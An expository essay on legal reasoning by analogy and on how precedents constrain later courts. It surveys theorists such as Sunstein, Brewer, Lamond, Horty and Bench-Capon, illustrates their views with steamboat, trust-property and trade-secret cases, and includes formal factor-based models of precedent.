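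*Analogy in the Supreme Court* reports the sceptics' complaint that when judges don't state their rules for which similarities matter, they hide how much new law they are making. Its example is *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a floating home with no engine or rudder was a "vessel". The home was clearly somewhat like a house and somewhat like a boat, but a reader who wants to know what the decision means for a floating restaurant needs to know why the Court thought the missing rudder mattered.

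Sherwin still wants judges to keep looking for analogies. Her essay answers Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist who had argued that judges make poor rules because they focus too much on the case in front of them and so mistake its facts for typical ones. A judge who must search for analogies reads about other people's disputes, and may discover that a rule she was about to change has worked well elsewhere. She is also likely to settle on a narrow reason, which does less damage if it turns out to be bad. These benefits come from the search, so judges would get them even if the analogies proved nothing.

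This defense is plausible, though Sherwin acknowledges that she has no data for it. She also accepts the awkward consequence that a judge who agrees with her cannot rationally follow an analogy to a result the judge thinks is wrong. The good effects therefore depend on judges drawing analogies out of habit and not examining the practice too closely.

### Agreeing on a result without agreeing on a theory

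Cass Sunstein, whom Alexander singled out for criticism, defended analogy as a way for people with different values to live under the same law. In "On Analogical Reasoning" (1993) and a later book, he argued that judges can find modest principles by comparing cases, without first settling what justice or liberty requires. The principle can differ from the one the earlier judges gave, and a later court may replace it. Sunstein called the results incompletely theorized agreements, because people agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, but leave the deeper questions open.

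Alexander illustrates the idea with three English cases about lost property. In the first, a man found banknotes on the floor of a shop, and the court let him keep them against the shopkeeper. In the second, a man found gold rings in the mud of a pool, and the court gave them to the landowner. In the third, the army had taken over a house whose owner had never lived there. A soldier found a brooch above a window, and the judge gave it to him. A follower of Bentham, who judges laws by the happiness they produce, and a follower of Robert Nozick, who judges them by individual rights, can both think that the brooch was more like the banknotes than the rings. They might agree, for instance, on the very narrow principle that an owner who has never moved into a house has little claim to things inside it that he knew nothing about.

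Sunstein conceded to the critics that nobody can draw an analogy without some standard for deciding which similarities are relevant, and that the method of analogy does not supply that standard. Comparing the banknotes with the brooch may help a judge think of the principle about absent owners, but she has to decide on other grounds whether the principle is fair.

He replied that reasoning from high principle constrains judges even less, citing *Buck v. Bell* (1927). In that case the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had classed as feeble-minded. Justice Holmes reasoned that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting her Fallopian tubes. A principle that the public good may require sacrifices from individuals does cover sterilization, but it also covers nearly anything else. Vaccination, however, is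 a brief intrusion that usually protects the person who receives it, whereas sterilization permanently takes away the ability to have children. A judge who had to compare the two carefully would have found it harder to reason as Holmes did. Critics of analogy could answer that Holmes was himself drawing a terrible analogy. The example is therefore better evidence against careless generality than against the use of principles.

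People don't always agree on the small questions either. On Sunstein's account, judges who disagree about why anyone should be liable for another's loss might still agree that a locked stateroom is like a room at an inn. But in *McKee v. Owen*, Christiancy and Campbell disagreed about whether the innkeepers' rule deserved to be extended, and comparing more boats with more inns would not have settled that.

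### Guessing a rule and testing it

Scott Brewer, a Harvard law professor, agrees with Alexander that a good analogy needs a rule, but he thinks cases help people find it. In his 1996 account, a court begins in doubt, with some past cases pointing one way and some the other. It then guesses at a rule that would sort them. Brewer compares this to a scientist thinking of a hypothesis to explain a puzzling observation, and he does not believe anyone could write instructions for it. Next, the court asks whether some good purpose or policy explains and justifies the rule. If none does, or if the rule gives an unacceptable result in another case, the court revises the rule or reconsiders the purpose. The court applies the rule to the dispute only after these checks.

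Brewer's chapter in Kaptein and van der Velden applies the method to a contract for the sale of a farm. The sale includes "all cows, chickens, pigs, sheep, and other farm animals", and the farmer has a pet dog that sometimes herds the sheep. The buyer points out that the dog helps the farm earn money, as the cows, chickens and pigs do. He argues that the sale includes every animal that produces income, because the custom of the trade is to treat whatever contributes to a farm's income as part of the farm. The farmer agrees that the dog helps to produce income but says that this is not enough unless both parties meant to include the animal. Her rule rests on the principle that an unclear contract means what the parties intended. The buyer and the farmer describe the dog in the same way but disagree about the rule, and each offers a purpose to support their own.

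In *Adams*, the rule might be that anyone who rents out private rooms for the night, and whose staff could easily rob the people asleep in them, must repay what thieves take. This rule covers inns and steamers but not sleeping cars with open berths. Its purpose is to protect people who have to trust their host. A judge could test the rule by imagining a hospital patient who pays for a private room and wakes to find his watch gone. The rule makes the hospital liable even if its nurses were careful. A judge who finds this unacceptable has to amend the rule, perhaps by limiting it to businesses whose main service is lodging. But the *Drew*'s main service was transport, so that amendment would also exempt the steamboat company, and the judge would have to find a better one or accept that hospitals must pay.

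This use of cases is more informative than asking whether a steamboat is "like" an inn, because it shows where an argument can fail. It doesn't fully answer Alexander, who says that a rule built to fit bad decisions will be a bad rule, however carefully a court builds it. Not everyone thinks the rule strengthens the argument, either. In the same volume as Brewer's chapter, edited by Kaptein and van der Velden, the philosopher Martin Golding holds that one can always turn an analogy into a valid deduction by adding a premise, but that the new premise makes the conclusion no more plausible. A judge who doubts that steamboats should be treated like inns will also doubt any rule that says they should.

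### What made the steamer like an inn?

Lloyd Weinreb, also a Harvard law professor, thought critics were wrong to fault analogy for falling short of deduction and induction. His *Legal Reason* (2005) describes an analogical argument as reasoning by example, in which a person solves a problem by looking at how someone solved a similar one. He traces this ability to an innate capacity to recognize the general in the particular, which people use constantly and trained lawyers apply to legal materials. *Adams* is one of his main cases. On this view, O'Brien could see, as any experienced judge might, that a passenger locked in his stateroom was in the position of a guest at an inn, without first needing a rule about everyone who rents out beds.

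Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading advocate of the economic analysis of law, rejected this in a 2006 review of the book. A post on a law blog, *Analogies* (2006), quotes him as calling reasoning by analogy "a surface phenomenon", a way of writing opinions. Posner argued that the policy behind innkeepers' liability decided *Adams*, because the court had to ask why the law made innkeepers pay for thefts they had not negligently allowed, and whether making steamboat operators pay would serve the same purpose. O'Brien's opinion supports this reading, since he discussed trust and the opportunities for theft before he called the *Drew* a floating inn.

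But the policy applies at least as strongly to a passenger in an open berth, so if it alone decided *Adams*, *Carpenter* should have been decided the other way. Either O'Brien was wrong to leave *Carpenter* standing, or he was also relying on something else, perhaps the protection that a locked door leads a traveler to expect. Posner could call that a policy too, but a judge is most likely to notice it by comparing the two cases.

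Patry (2006), in *Copyright and Analogical Reasoning*, points out that Weinreb and Posner had a similar argument about copyright. American law at the time gave composers and authors control over public performances of their work for profit. The Supreme Court held in 1931 that a hotel performed music when it relayed radio broadcasts to its guests, and in 1968 that a cable company did not perform films when its antennas carried distant television signals into people's homes. The Court treated the cable company as more like a viewer than a broadcaster. Both comparisons are easy to make, since the company received signals like a viewer and passed them on like a broadcaster. But calling the company a viewer does not settle whether the people who made the films should be paid for the extra audience.

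Weinreb's view is more convincing as a description of how people think. Suppose a woman has a drawer that sticks, remembers that rubbing soap on a window frame once freed it, and tries soap on the drawer. She has no rule about which household objects soap will free, but her attempt is still reasonable. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) defend a version of this view for law, arguing that lawyers do perceive a similarity first, but that their knowledge and training shape what they perceive. An experienced judge may therefore immediately see a connection between two cases that a newcomer would miss.

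But the woman finds out within a minute whether she was right, by seeing whether the drawer opens. O'Brien had no such test of whether steamboats should be liable like inns. Sherwin quotes Weinreb as calling analogy "a valid, albeit undemonstrable, form of reasoning", but that gives the company that has to pay Adams $160 little reason to accept the decision. *Thinking like a lawyer*, a sympathetic essay on Weinreb's book, says that his evidence does not rule out that people are following unstated rules. It tries to support him by arguing that we may rely on a way of reasoning if it tends to give correct results. That would justify trusting an expert who cannot explain herself, but only if we have some other way of telling which results are correct. The essay recognizes this and says that in law, which results are correct is a question for political philosophy.

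### How general must the reason be?

Anyone who extends a decision to a second case relies on a reason that covers at least two cases, so the reason behind an analogy is always general in this thin sense. Alexander and Sherwin want a stronger kind of generality, in which a rule determines the outcome of every case it covers.

A Dutch example in Brewer's chapter for Kaptein and van der Velden shows the difference. A statute said that selling a house does not end an existing tenant's lease, and the question arose whether giving it away would. Dutch lawyers reasoned that sales and gifts both transfer property, and that the statute rested on the principle that a transfer of property leaves the lease in place. So the tenant of a donated house could stay. But suppose the owner fails to repay a loan, and the bank takes the house and sells it at auction. This too is a transfer. If the principle holds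 without exception, the court that decided the gift case has also decided the bank case, which it may never have considered. If the principle means only that a transfer by itself is not enough reason to evict a tenant, the later court can still consider the bank's interests.

The weaker version is easier to believe, but the result no longer follows from it by itself. Shecaira (2013), in *Analogical Arguments in Ethics and Law*, argues that the best analogies contain a deduction from a principle. He notes that the deduction works only if the principle determines what ought to be done all things considered, not if it merely gives one side a point in its favor. Campbell could have agreed that a passenger's need to trust the crew counts in favor of making steamboat owners liable, and still ruled for the owners because he thought other considerations were stronger. Particularists, who hold that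 sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles, go further and deny that a feature that counts in one case must count at all in the next.

The impersonation cases also suggest that a reason can be general without being a complete rule. A court can say that the boyfriend's impersonator is guilty because the woman was mistaken about which person she was with. That reason commits the court to convicting a man who impersonates a fiancé, unless his case differs in some other way that matters, but it doesn't require the court to have a view about every lie people tell to get someone into bed.

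### Does the principle have to come first?

Philosophers have used a famous example by Judith Jarvis Thomson to argue about the order of reasoning. You wake up and find that kidnappers have connected you to a sick violinist, who needs to use your kidneys for nine months. He will die if you disconnect yourself, but most people think that you may. Thomson compared your situation with that of a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape.

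The philosopher Bruce Waller analyzed such arguments in four steps. First, we agree about the violinist. Second, the most plausible reason for our view is the principle that nobody has to sustain a life that became dependent on her through force. Third, the principle also covers the pregnancy. Fourth, consistency therefore requires us to say that the woman may end it. But Waller also said that people may discover the principle only after much thought, and Trudy Govier and Marcello Guarini saw a contradiction. They said that if nobody has found the principle when the argument begins, it cannot be one of the argument's premises.

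Guarini imagines a conversation in which Jack, who believes abortion is wrong even after rape, rejects the principle about force when Jill first suggests it. She then tells him about the violinist. He agrees that it would be all right to disconnect from the violinist, and after more discussion he changes his mind about abortion. Guarini says the example cannot have reminded Jack of a principle he had just rejected. Shecaira agrees but thinks this hardly matters, because Jill had the principle in mind from the start and used the violinist to persuade Jack of it.

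That seems right about Jill, so the demand that a principle come first looks rather weak. Jack was persuaded by an example whose principle he did not yet accept. This was not foolish, because he was surer about the violinist than about any general statement on force and dependence. Shecaira also allows that new examples may lead people to revise a principle they have already accepted. John Martin Fischer answered Thomson with an invented case, which raised doubts about her principle that the violinist had not. Brewer's judge, too, finds her rule while she is comparing cases. She needs to be able to defend it once she has found it, and as a judge she also needs to write it down, so that the losing party can challenge it and lawyers can work out what it means for other people.

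If Jack dislikes what the principle implies about abortion, he can decide that he was wrong about the violinist. A New York trial judge who disliked strict liability could not reject the inn cases in the same way. To avoid applying their rule to a steamboat, she would have had to find a difference between a steamboat and an inn.

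## What limits the freedom to distinguish a precedent?

After 1896, a New York trial judge who thought *Adams* was a bad decision could not overrule it. But the next passenger robbed on a steamer might have left his window open, carried $1,600, or traveled on a free pass. The judge could have used any of these facts to narrow the rule and decide for the steamboat company, and Harry Adams would still have won under the narrower rule. All three rulings would therefore respect the formal limits on distinguishing. Yet the open window looks like a fair reason to treat the second passenger differently, while the free pass looks more like an excuse. Theorists explain this difference in several ways, depending on what they think a court does when it sets a precedent.

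### Rules that later courts may narrow

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a precedent lays down a rule and that later courts may narrow it within the two formal limits on distinguishing.

Alexander and Sherwin think that these limits restrain nobody, because a judge who wants a forbidden rule can write an almost equivalent one that complies. Suppose a judge wants every honest recipient of trust property to keep it. She cannot adopt that rule, because the recipient in the trust case was honest but still lost. But if that recipient was given a necklace in March, the judge can rule that someone who did not pay may keep the property if she acted in good faith and received it in any month except March. This ruling complies because it keeps the old conditions and the first recipient still loses, yet it gives the judge the result she wanted for property received in the other eleven months.

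Raz explored a tighter limit, under which a later court may make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Aristotle had similarly recommended that when a statute gives the wrong result, the case be decided as the legislator would have decided it if he had been present. No sensible court would have made an exception for eleven months of the year, but the court in the trust case might well have made one for a recipient who had relied on the gift. Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption against narrowing, under which a judge would need a strong reason to depart from a rule that covers her case.

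Neither limit describes what common law courts do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, although either would be reasonable advice to judges. Judges sometimes ask what the earlier court would have said, but they often distinguish cases without asking, and no legal doctrine requires them to ask. They also don't usually treat distinguishing as an exceptional step that needs a special justification. A rule is meant to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences, so it would be strange to let every court make an exception whenever it found a suitable difference.

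The court hierarchy also makes it hard to see how a judge who distinguishes a precedent could be narrowing its rule. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, considers a trial judge who distinguishes a decision of the US Supreme Court. If she had amended the Supreme Court's rule, her version would bind the appeal courts above her, and it doesn't. Two trial judges may also distinguish the same decision in incompatible ways, and a single rule could not contain both amendments. Lawyers who rely on an exception cite the case that created it, but if the exception had become part of the original case's rule, they should be able to cite the original case. If each judge instead narrowed the rule only for the courts beneath her, the Supreme Court's rule would have a different content in different courtrooms.

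Alexander and Sherwin agree that rules are incompatible with a general power to distinguish, and they would give up the power. On their view, a court should apply the rule in a precedent unless it has the authority to overrule it. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, notes that they accept that their view does not match legal practice, because they doubt that precedents constrain anyone on the alternative view. Under their approach, a lower court would have to take the trust property from the woman who borrowed money against it, even if every judge on the court thought that her reliance made a difference.

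Some theorists who reject rules say that the justification for a decision binds later courts. This explains why judges spend pages on their reasoning and little effort on drafting a precise ruling. It also gives a simple account of distinguishing, in which a court may depart from a precedent when the original justification does not apply to the new facts. But courts also regularly distinguish cases because of competing considerations, even when the original justification does apply. One justification for the trust decision was that nobody can transfer a greater interest in property than he has. That applies just as well to a recipient who relied on the gift, but a court could still distinguish her case because of her reliance. The proposal would also turn analogies into binding law. If the justification for the innkeepers' rule had bound O'Brien, he would have had to extend the rule to steamboats.

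### What the first court weighed

On Lamond's view, a precedent settles how the reasons balanced in one case. In the trust case, two considerations favored the recipient. The trustee had legal power to transfer the property, and upholding such transfers makes dealings in property more secure. The principle that nobody can transfer more than he has favored the beneficiary. Neither the recipient nor the beneficiary knew about the breach, so their ignorance gave neither a stronger claim. The ratio lists the facts that gave the beneficiary the stronger claim, and later judges should follow it in similar cases if other things are equal.

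This fits two habits of common law judges that would be puzzling if they were making rules. They describe the facts at length, including many that do not appear in the ratio, because they are recording everything they weighed. They also care little about the exact wording of the ratio, because its force comes from the facts it refers to.

The view has the most trouble with a judge who believes that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly. She thinks the reasons never favored the beneficiary, so she might say that the precedent should cover as little as possible and that any difference is enough to distinguish it. Lamond considers telling her to ask how the first court would have weighed the new facts, but courts are not required to do this, which is also the problem with Raz's suggestion. He relies instead on the test described earlier, whether the new fact strengthens the case against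 the first result.

This test shows why the open window is a better distinction than the free pass in the steamer cases. A passenger who leaves his window open has made the theft easier, which strengthens the company's side. A passenger with a free pass has to trust the crew while he sleeps, just as Adams did. The company might answer that it should not have to insure people who pay nothing. Under the test, a judge would then have to use her own judgment to decide whether that argument adds anything to the company's case.

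### Ranking the reasons

John Horty turned Lamond's idea into a formal model. Horty describes a case by its factors, which are types of fact that each favor one side. The side a factor favors matters because some differences between cases make a precedent easier to apply. Rigoni gives the example of a minor who cancels a contract and wins, even though he looked like an adult. If a second minor looks his age, his case differs from the first, but the difference helps him. A model that only counted similarities would treat this difference as a weakness.

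In the version that Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out, a case has three parts:

- X, the set of all the factors present;
- R, the winning reason, which is a set of factors from X that all favor the winner and on which the court rested its decision;
- s, the side that won.

In the trust case, p1 (breach of trust) and p2 (no payment) favor the beneficiary, while d1 (the trustee had power to transfer the property) and d2 (the recipient acted in good faith) favor the recipient. So X is {p1, p2, d1, d2}, R is {p1, p2}, and s is the beneficiary.

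Under the decision, a reason V for the winning side ranks above a reason U for the losing side if V contains every factor in R and every factor in U was present in X. The court therefore ranked {p1, p2} above {d1, d2}. It also ranked {p1, p2} above {d1} and {d2} separately, because if breach of trust and no payment outweigh the recipient's two factors together, they outweigh either one. Any reason that adds further factors in the beneficiary's favor to {p1, p2} also ranks above {d1, d2}, {d1} and {d2}.

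In Horty's reason model, the only constraint is that a court may decide a new case for a particular side and reason only if adding that decision leaves the case base consistent. A case base is inconsistent if its decisions rank one reason above another and also rank the second above the first. If the only consistent decisions favor one side, that side must win.

The second recipient's reliance on the gift is a new factor, d3, and the facts of her case are {p1, p2, d1, d2, d3}. The table shows what happens if the trust case is the only precedent.

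| Winner and reason in the second case | Ranking this would create | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, {d2} | {d2} above {p1, p2} | No |
| Recipient, {d1, d2} | {d1, d2} above {p1, p2} | No |
| Recipient, {d3} | {d3} above {p1, p2} | Yes |
| Recipient, {d2, d3} | {d2, d3} above {p1, p2} | Yes |
| Beneficiary, {p1, p2} | {p1, p2} above {d1, d2, d3} | Yes |

The model therefore matches Lamond's view that reliance can distinguish the precedent but good faith alone cannot. The judge may also decide for the beneficiary, which extends the precedent to recipients who relied.

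The definitions imply that two decisions for opposite sides contradict each other exactly when the winning reason in each was also present in the other case. The beneficiary's winning reason in the first case, {p1, p2}, is also present in the second. Deciding the second case on good faith, {d2}, would therefore contradict the first decision, because good faith was present in the first case too, but deciding it on reliance, {d3}, would not, because the first case involved no reliance.

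The second court's choice among the permitted reasons can affect the next litigant's case. Suppose a third recipient relied on the gift but did not act in good faith, because she suspected a breach. If the second court's reason was {d3}, it ranked reliance alone above the beneficiary's factors, so the third recipient also wins unless a judge treats her suspicion as a new factor for the beneficiary. If the reason was {d2, d3}, the third recipient lacks part of it, and a judge can decide either way. A careful judge who wants to avoid unexpected results in later cases would therefore include good faith in her reason, even though reliance alone would have avoided a contradiction.

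A precedent also constrains later judges more when the losing side had more reasons in its favor. In Rigoni's example, a buyer pays $50 for fifty widgets under an oral agreement, the seller never delivers them, and a court orders delivery. If the seller had no defense, the court has ranked an oral agreement above nothing, so the decision binds only when a later seller has no defense either. If the court enforced the agreement even though component prices had risen so much that making the widgets would cost the seller $10,000, later sellers cannot avoid delivery by pleading that kind of hardship alone. But if a law has since made widgets illegal, a judge can rule for the seller, and her decision adds another ranking for later judges to respect.

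### The match with narrowed rules

Horty's model permits exactly the same decisions as the view that courts narrow rules, though the two appear different. Horty proved this equivalence in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015).

The trust example shows why one would expect this. On the narrowing view, a judge who wants to decide for the second recipient must add an exception to the rule that people who did not pay must return trust property. She can make an exception for reliance but not for good faith, because a good-faith exception would have let the first recipient keep the property. In general, a judge can add her winning reason to the old rule as an exception as long as that reason was not present in the old case. She must meet the same condition to avoid a contradiction between the rankings.

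We cannot tell from judges' decisions alone whether they are narrowing rules or ranking reasons. The better description is the one that makes more sense of what they are doing, and Rigoni's points about the court hierarchy favor ranking. On his account, a trial judge who distinguishes a Supreme Court decision leaves the old rule in place and adds one that takes priority over it on certain facts, whereas a court that overrules the decision deletes the old rule. The trial judge's new rule binds only the courts below her, so she has not changed the law for the courts above her.

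Horty prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking piece by piece. He illustrates this with two parents who agree to respect each other's decisions. The mother lets their nine-year-old daughter stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next night the father sends their twelve-year-old son to bed because he has not done his homework. The father could not have relied on the boy's unfinished dinner, because the girl had not finished hers either and was still allowed to stay up. He need not share his wife's views on bedtime, and they need not write a complete set of household rules, as long as neither reverses the other's judgments.

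The equivalence also means that if the limits on narrowing are weak, so is the ranking, because both permit the same decisions. The judge who wanted to protect honest recipients could treat receiving a gift in April as a factor for the recipient, and under the model she could decide on that basis. Lamond would object that the month is no reason to let anyone keep trust property. Horty can agree, but the objection is about which facts count as factors, and someone has to decide that before applying the model.

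### Reading the reason out of the case

The reason model depends on later judges respecting the reason the first court gave. Horty also describes a result model, which ignores that reason and imposes only the a fortiori constraint, under which judges must decide a new case the same way as the precedent if it is at least as strong for the winning side. A new case is at least as strong if it has every factor that favored the winner in the precedent and no factor favoring the loser that the precedent lacked.

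In the trust example the two models agree, because the court relied on every factor in the beneficiary's favor. Now suppose that the first beneficiary was also a child, which counts in her favor, but that the court mentioned only the breach and the lack of payment. If an adult beneficiary then sues on otherwise identical facts, the models disagree. The adult wins under the reason model, because the court ranked the breach and lack of payment above good faith and the power to transfer without relying on the beneficiary's age. Under the result model the judge may decide either way, because the adult's case is slightly weaker than the child's.

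A judge who would like to decide against the adult can say that the first case was really about protecting children, regardless of the judgment's wording. Mullins calls this technique restrictive reinterpretation, and Lord Denning's remark about paint shops was a joke about it. In Mullins's example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's assistance dog, and a court finds discrimination because the animal was an assistance dog. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. When a passenger arrives with an unleashed assistance dog, a later court says that the first decision required both an assistance dog and a leash.

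Courts have distinguished precedents in serious cases by adding conditions to them. English law once had a doctrine of common employment, under which an employer did not have to compensate a worker injured by a fellow employee's carelessness. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it in some cases by reading the old decisions as limited to employees engaged in the same activity. The result may have been welcome, but the earlier courts had not relied on that condition.

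Mullins proves that if courts may reinterpret precedents in this way without restriction, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. A judge can add every factor that favored the winner to the winning reason, and the precedent then binds only in cases at least as strong for that side as the original, whatever reason the first court gave.

One way to resist this is to treat the missing fact as a new factor on the other side. An unleashed dog is arguably a danger, so the airline can distinguish the first case in the ordinary way. But the absence of a fact that helps one side does not always help the other. If a company sues a rival for stealing its trade secrets, evidence that the rival bribed an employee helps the company, but the absence of a bribe does not help the rival's defense. And if the evidence does not show whether a dog was on a leash, the court would have to decide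 whether to treat it as unleashed.

Theorists disagree about how to classify restrictive reinterpretation. Lamond counts it as a common way of distinguishing. Horty calls it "negative distinguishing" and considers it overruling in disguise. Mullins also treats it as overruling, but of a restricted kind, and proposes further limits on when courts may do it. Horty and Mullins seem right about the clear cases. A judge who says that the trust case concerned only children is rejecting the first court's reason as insufficient, not just finding a new reason against the adult beneficiary. But judgments often leave room for argument about what the reason was, as the snail in the ginger beer showed, and a judge may then sincerely believe that she is only reading the precedent carefully.

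### Sixty-seven million possible cases

A set of precedents divides disputes into three groups: those the plaintiff must win, those the defendant must win, and those a court may decide either way. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes precedent this way and gives the example of a trade secret dispute. The plaintiff had taken security measures, and the defendant had deceived the plaintiff. In the defendant's favor, the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The plaintiff won because of the deception. If the same facts arise again without the disclosure, the plaintiff must win, because the defendant's case is weaker than before. But if a new defendant bribed an employee and could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, a court may decide for either side,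 because no earlier court has compared those two factors.

The freedom of later courts depends on how many possible cases are undecided. The usual list of factors for American trade secrets law comes from CATO, a program that Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach students to argue from cases. It has thirteen factors for each side, and each factor can be present or absent, which gives 2^26, or 67,108,864, possible cases. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, argues that with so many possibilities it is too easy to find a factor that distinguishes a precedent.

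Under these definitions, a single precedent settles few cases. Suppose the plaintiff won with two factors on each side. On the result model, the decision binds a later court only if both of the plaintiff's factors are present again and the defendant has no factor beyond the original two. The plaintiff's other eleven factors may be present or absent, and so may the defendant's two. The decision therefore settles 2^11 × 2^2 = 8,192 cases, or one in 8,192 of all possible cases. If the court relied on only one of the plaintiff's two factors, the decision settles twice as many cases on the reason model, or one in 4,096.

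These fractions overstate judges' freedom, because every combination of factors counts equally in them. The skeptic who used the ugly duckling theorem made the same assumption about properties. Many of the 67 million combinations will never reach a court, and some are impossible, such as a plaintiff who both took security measures and took none. Real disputes tend to resemble earlier ones, so a precedent may settle a larger share of real lawsuits than of imaginable ones. But a lawyer who wants to distinguish a precedent needs only one new factor in her client's favor, and with thirteen to choose from she will often find one.

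### Comparing cases issue by issue

Bench-Capon suggests that lawyers can distinguish precedents so easily because the models compare whole cases. A court deciding a trade secrets claim asks whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret, and whether the defendant obtained it wrongfully and used it. Bench-Capon proposes applying precedents to each of these issues separately.

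He works through an invented dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee to get the plaintiff's secret. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had disclosed the information to outsiders, and competitors could have discovered it by examining the product. In the precedent, also invented, the defendant used deception, and the plaintiff won even though the information had been disclosed and was available elsewhere. Compared as wholes, the cases differ in two ways that help the new defendant. The new defendant deceived no one, and competitors could have reverse-engineered the plaintiff's product.

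The first difference disappears when the issues are considered separately, because bribery and deception are both wrongful ways of getting information, and the defendant does not deny that bribery is wrongful. On whether the plaintiff kept the information secret, both cases involve security measures, which favor the plaintiff, and disclosure to outsiders, which favors the defendant. The court in the precedent decided that issue for the plaintiff. The possibility of reverse engineering remains a difference, but it concerns only the value of the information.

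For that issue Bench-Capon turns to a real decision, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), about the recipe for a drink, Lynchburg Lemonade. The distillery argued that the recipe could not be a trade secret because others could easily copy it. The Alabama court replied that ease of copying was evidence to weigh with the rest and did not by itself defeat the claim. Bench-Capon reads the decision as ranking security measures above ease of copying. *Mason* can settle this issue even though a lawyer comparing whole cases could object that it involved a breach of confidence and not a bribe, because how the defendant got the recipe has no bearing on whether it was worth protecting.

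In theory, the gain in constraint is large. In Bench-Capon's scheme, each issue depends directly on at most five factors or subsidiary issues, so it has at most 2^5 = 32 possible combinations. Some issues have far fewer. Whether the plaintiff took adequate care with outsiders depends only on whether it disclosed the information to them and whether it restricted what they could do with it. Only three of the four combinations are possible, because the plaintiff can't restrict the use of information it never disclosed. Bench-Capon calculates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue, even on the result model. An earlier program that predicted the outcomes of trade secrets cases used more than 180, so the number is realistic for one field of law.

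But the 150 cases would have to settle different conflicts. Real disputes tend to cluster, and fifty decisions about disclosure to outsiders might all settle the same conflict while leaving another issue untouched. The figure comes from counting the branches of a diagram. Finding out how often precedents leave a court free in practice would require testing a real case base on disputes that arose later.

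The diagram also depends on Bench-Capon's own judgments. To make *Mason* fit, he lists security measures as evidence both that information was valuable and that it was kept secret, which the scheme he started from did not do. This is reasonable, since people seldom protect worthless information, but another lawyer could have drawn the diagram differently and found that *Mason* settled less. Separating the issues also assumes that judges do not trade them against each other. A court outraged by bribery might be more forgiving about the plaintiff's careless security, and the more judges weigh issues together in this way, the less each precedent settles. Bench-Capon allows that they may need to do so in some areas.

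Another difficulty is that most facts come in degrees. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists, among the factors courts should consider, the extent of the plaintiff's security measures and how easily others could acquire the information. A padlock and a guarded vault are both security measures, but a judge who wants to avoid a precedent can decide that the padlock was not enough to count. The factor is then absent, and the precedent's ranking does not apply.

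This method can also explain a past decision using a ranking that did not limit the judges who made it. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, Boeing gave the manufacturer Sierracin confidential drawings so that it could make cockpit windows, and Sierracin signed more than 270 contracts promising to keep such information secret. After Boeing stopped buying from it, Sierracin kept making the windows to sell as spare parts. Boeing sued and won in 1987. Bench-Capon explains part of the result with a ranking from *Trandes*, in which restrictions on disclosure outweighed the disclosure itself. The ranking helps explain why Boeing won, but it could not have bound the court because *Trandes* was not decided until 1993.

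### Can anyone compare reasons across cases?

Lamond's test requires judges to compare the strength of reasons in different cases. In a 1989 article, Alexander argued that such comparisons are not generally possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions this objection but does not answer it.

A judge who disagrees with the trust case would find the comparison hard. She thinks that good faith should have been enough for the recipient to win. She can infer from the precedent that good faith and the power to transfer weighed less than the breach and the lack of payment, but not how much less. A modest new fact might change the result if the first court thought the case was close, but even a substantial act of reliance might not be enough if the court thought it was obvious. She cannot settle this by using her own sense of the weights, because she thinks the recipient should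 have won even without a new fact.

The reason model partly avoids the problem because it uses only the order of reasons. In Rigoni's presentation, the judge only has to check whether the recipient's side now includes a factor that the first court did not find outweighed. If it doesn't, she must follow the precedent, and if it does, she may decide for either side. Alexander's objection therefore does not affect the cases in which the model requires a result, because the judge can tell that a defense must fail if a stronger one failed, even if she doesn't know by how much the beneficiary won the first case.

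The drawback of Horty's model is that a slight new factor frees the judge as completely as a weighty one. Suppose the recipient had relied on the gift only by buying a frame for a painting. If this counts in her favor at all, then under the model a judge may rule for her on that ground. Lamond would say that the judge may do so only if the frame really makes a difference to the balance, which requires the comparison Alexander doubts a judge can make. Horty's model thus makes exact the part of Lamond's view that was already fairly clear, but leaves the harder part, weighing the new factor, to the judge.

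More precedents can reduce the difficulty. If one court ranks reliance above breach and no payment, and an earlier court ranked breach and no payment above good faith, then reliance seems to be a stronger reason than good faith, even though no court has compared them directly. Rigoni suggests using such chains to judge which similarities between cases are important. He concedes that no realistic case base would supply a complete order of weights, so judges would still have to weigh some similarities themselves.

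Stevens accepts that any realistic account of precedent leaves judges some discretion, and that they could easily abuse it. A cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes another for cleaning hers can claim to be consistent by pointing out that one of them has a missing tooth. To prevent this kind of abuse, Stevens would have the judge match the two cases in detail before deciding. The earlier opinion establishes which features are relevant, and the judge may not dismiss them. The judge must find something in the new case to correspond to each feature in the ratio, and only then ask whether any relevant difference counts against following the precedent. Stevens argues that this makes the judge notice the best case for following a precedent she might have set aside too quickly, and also helps her see good reasons for distinguishing it.

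This answers hasty judges more than it answers Alexander, since the judge still has to decide which differences are relevant. Rigoni argues that the features that matter in Stevens's account are factors under another name, and that both her account and Horty's take for granted which side each factor favors. Suppose a court has allowed a mother to claim for the distress of seeing her child injured, and a kindergarten teacher makes a similar claim about a pupil. Before anyone can rank the reasons or match the cases, a judge has to decide whether a teacher's relationship with a pupil is close enough to count. To do that, she needs to know a good deal about mothers, teachers and small children that isn't in the precedent.

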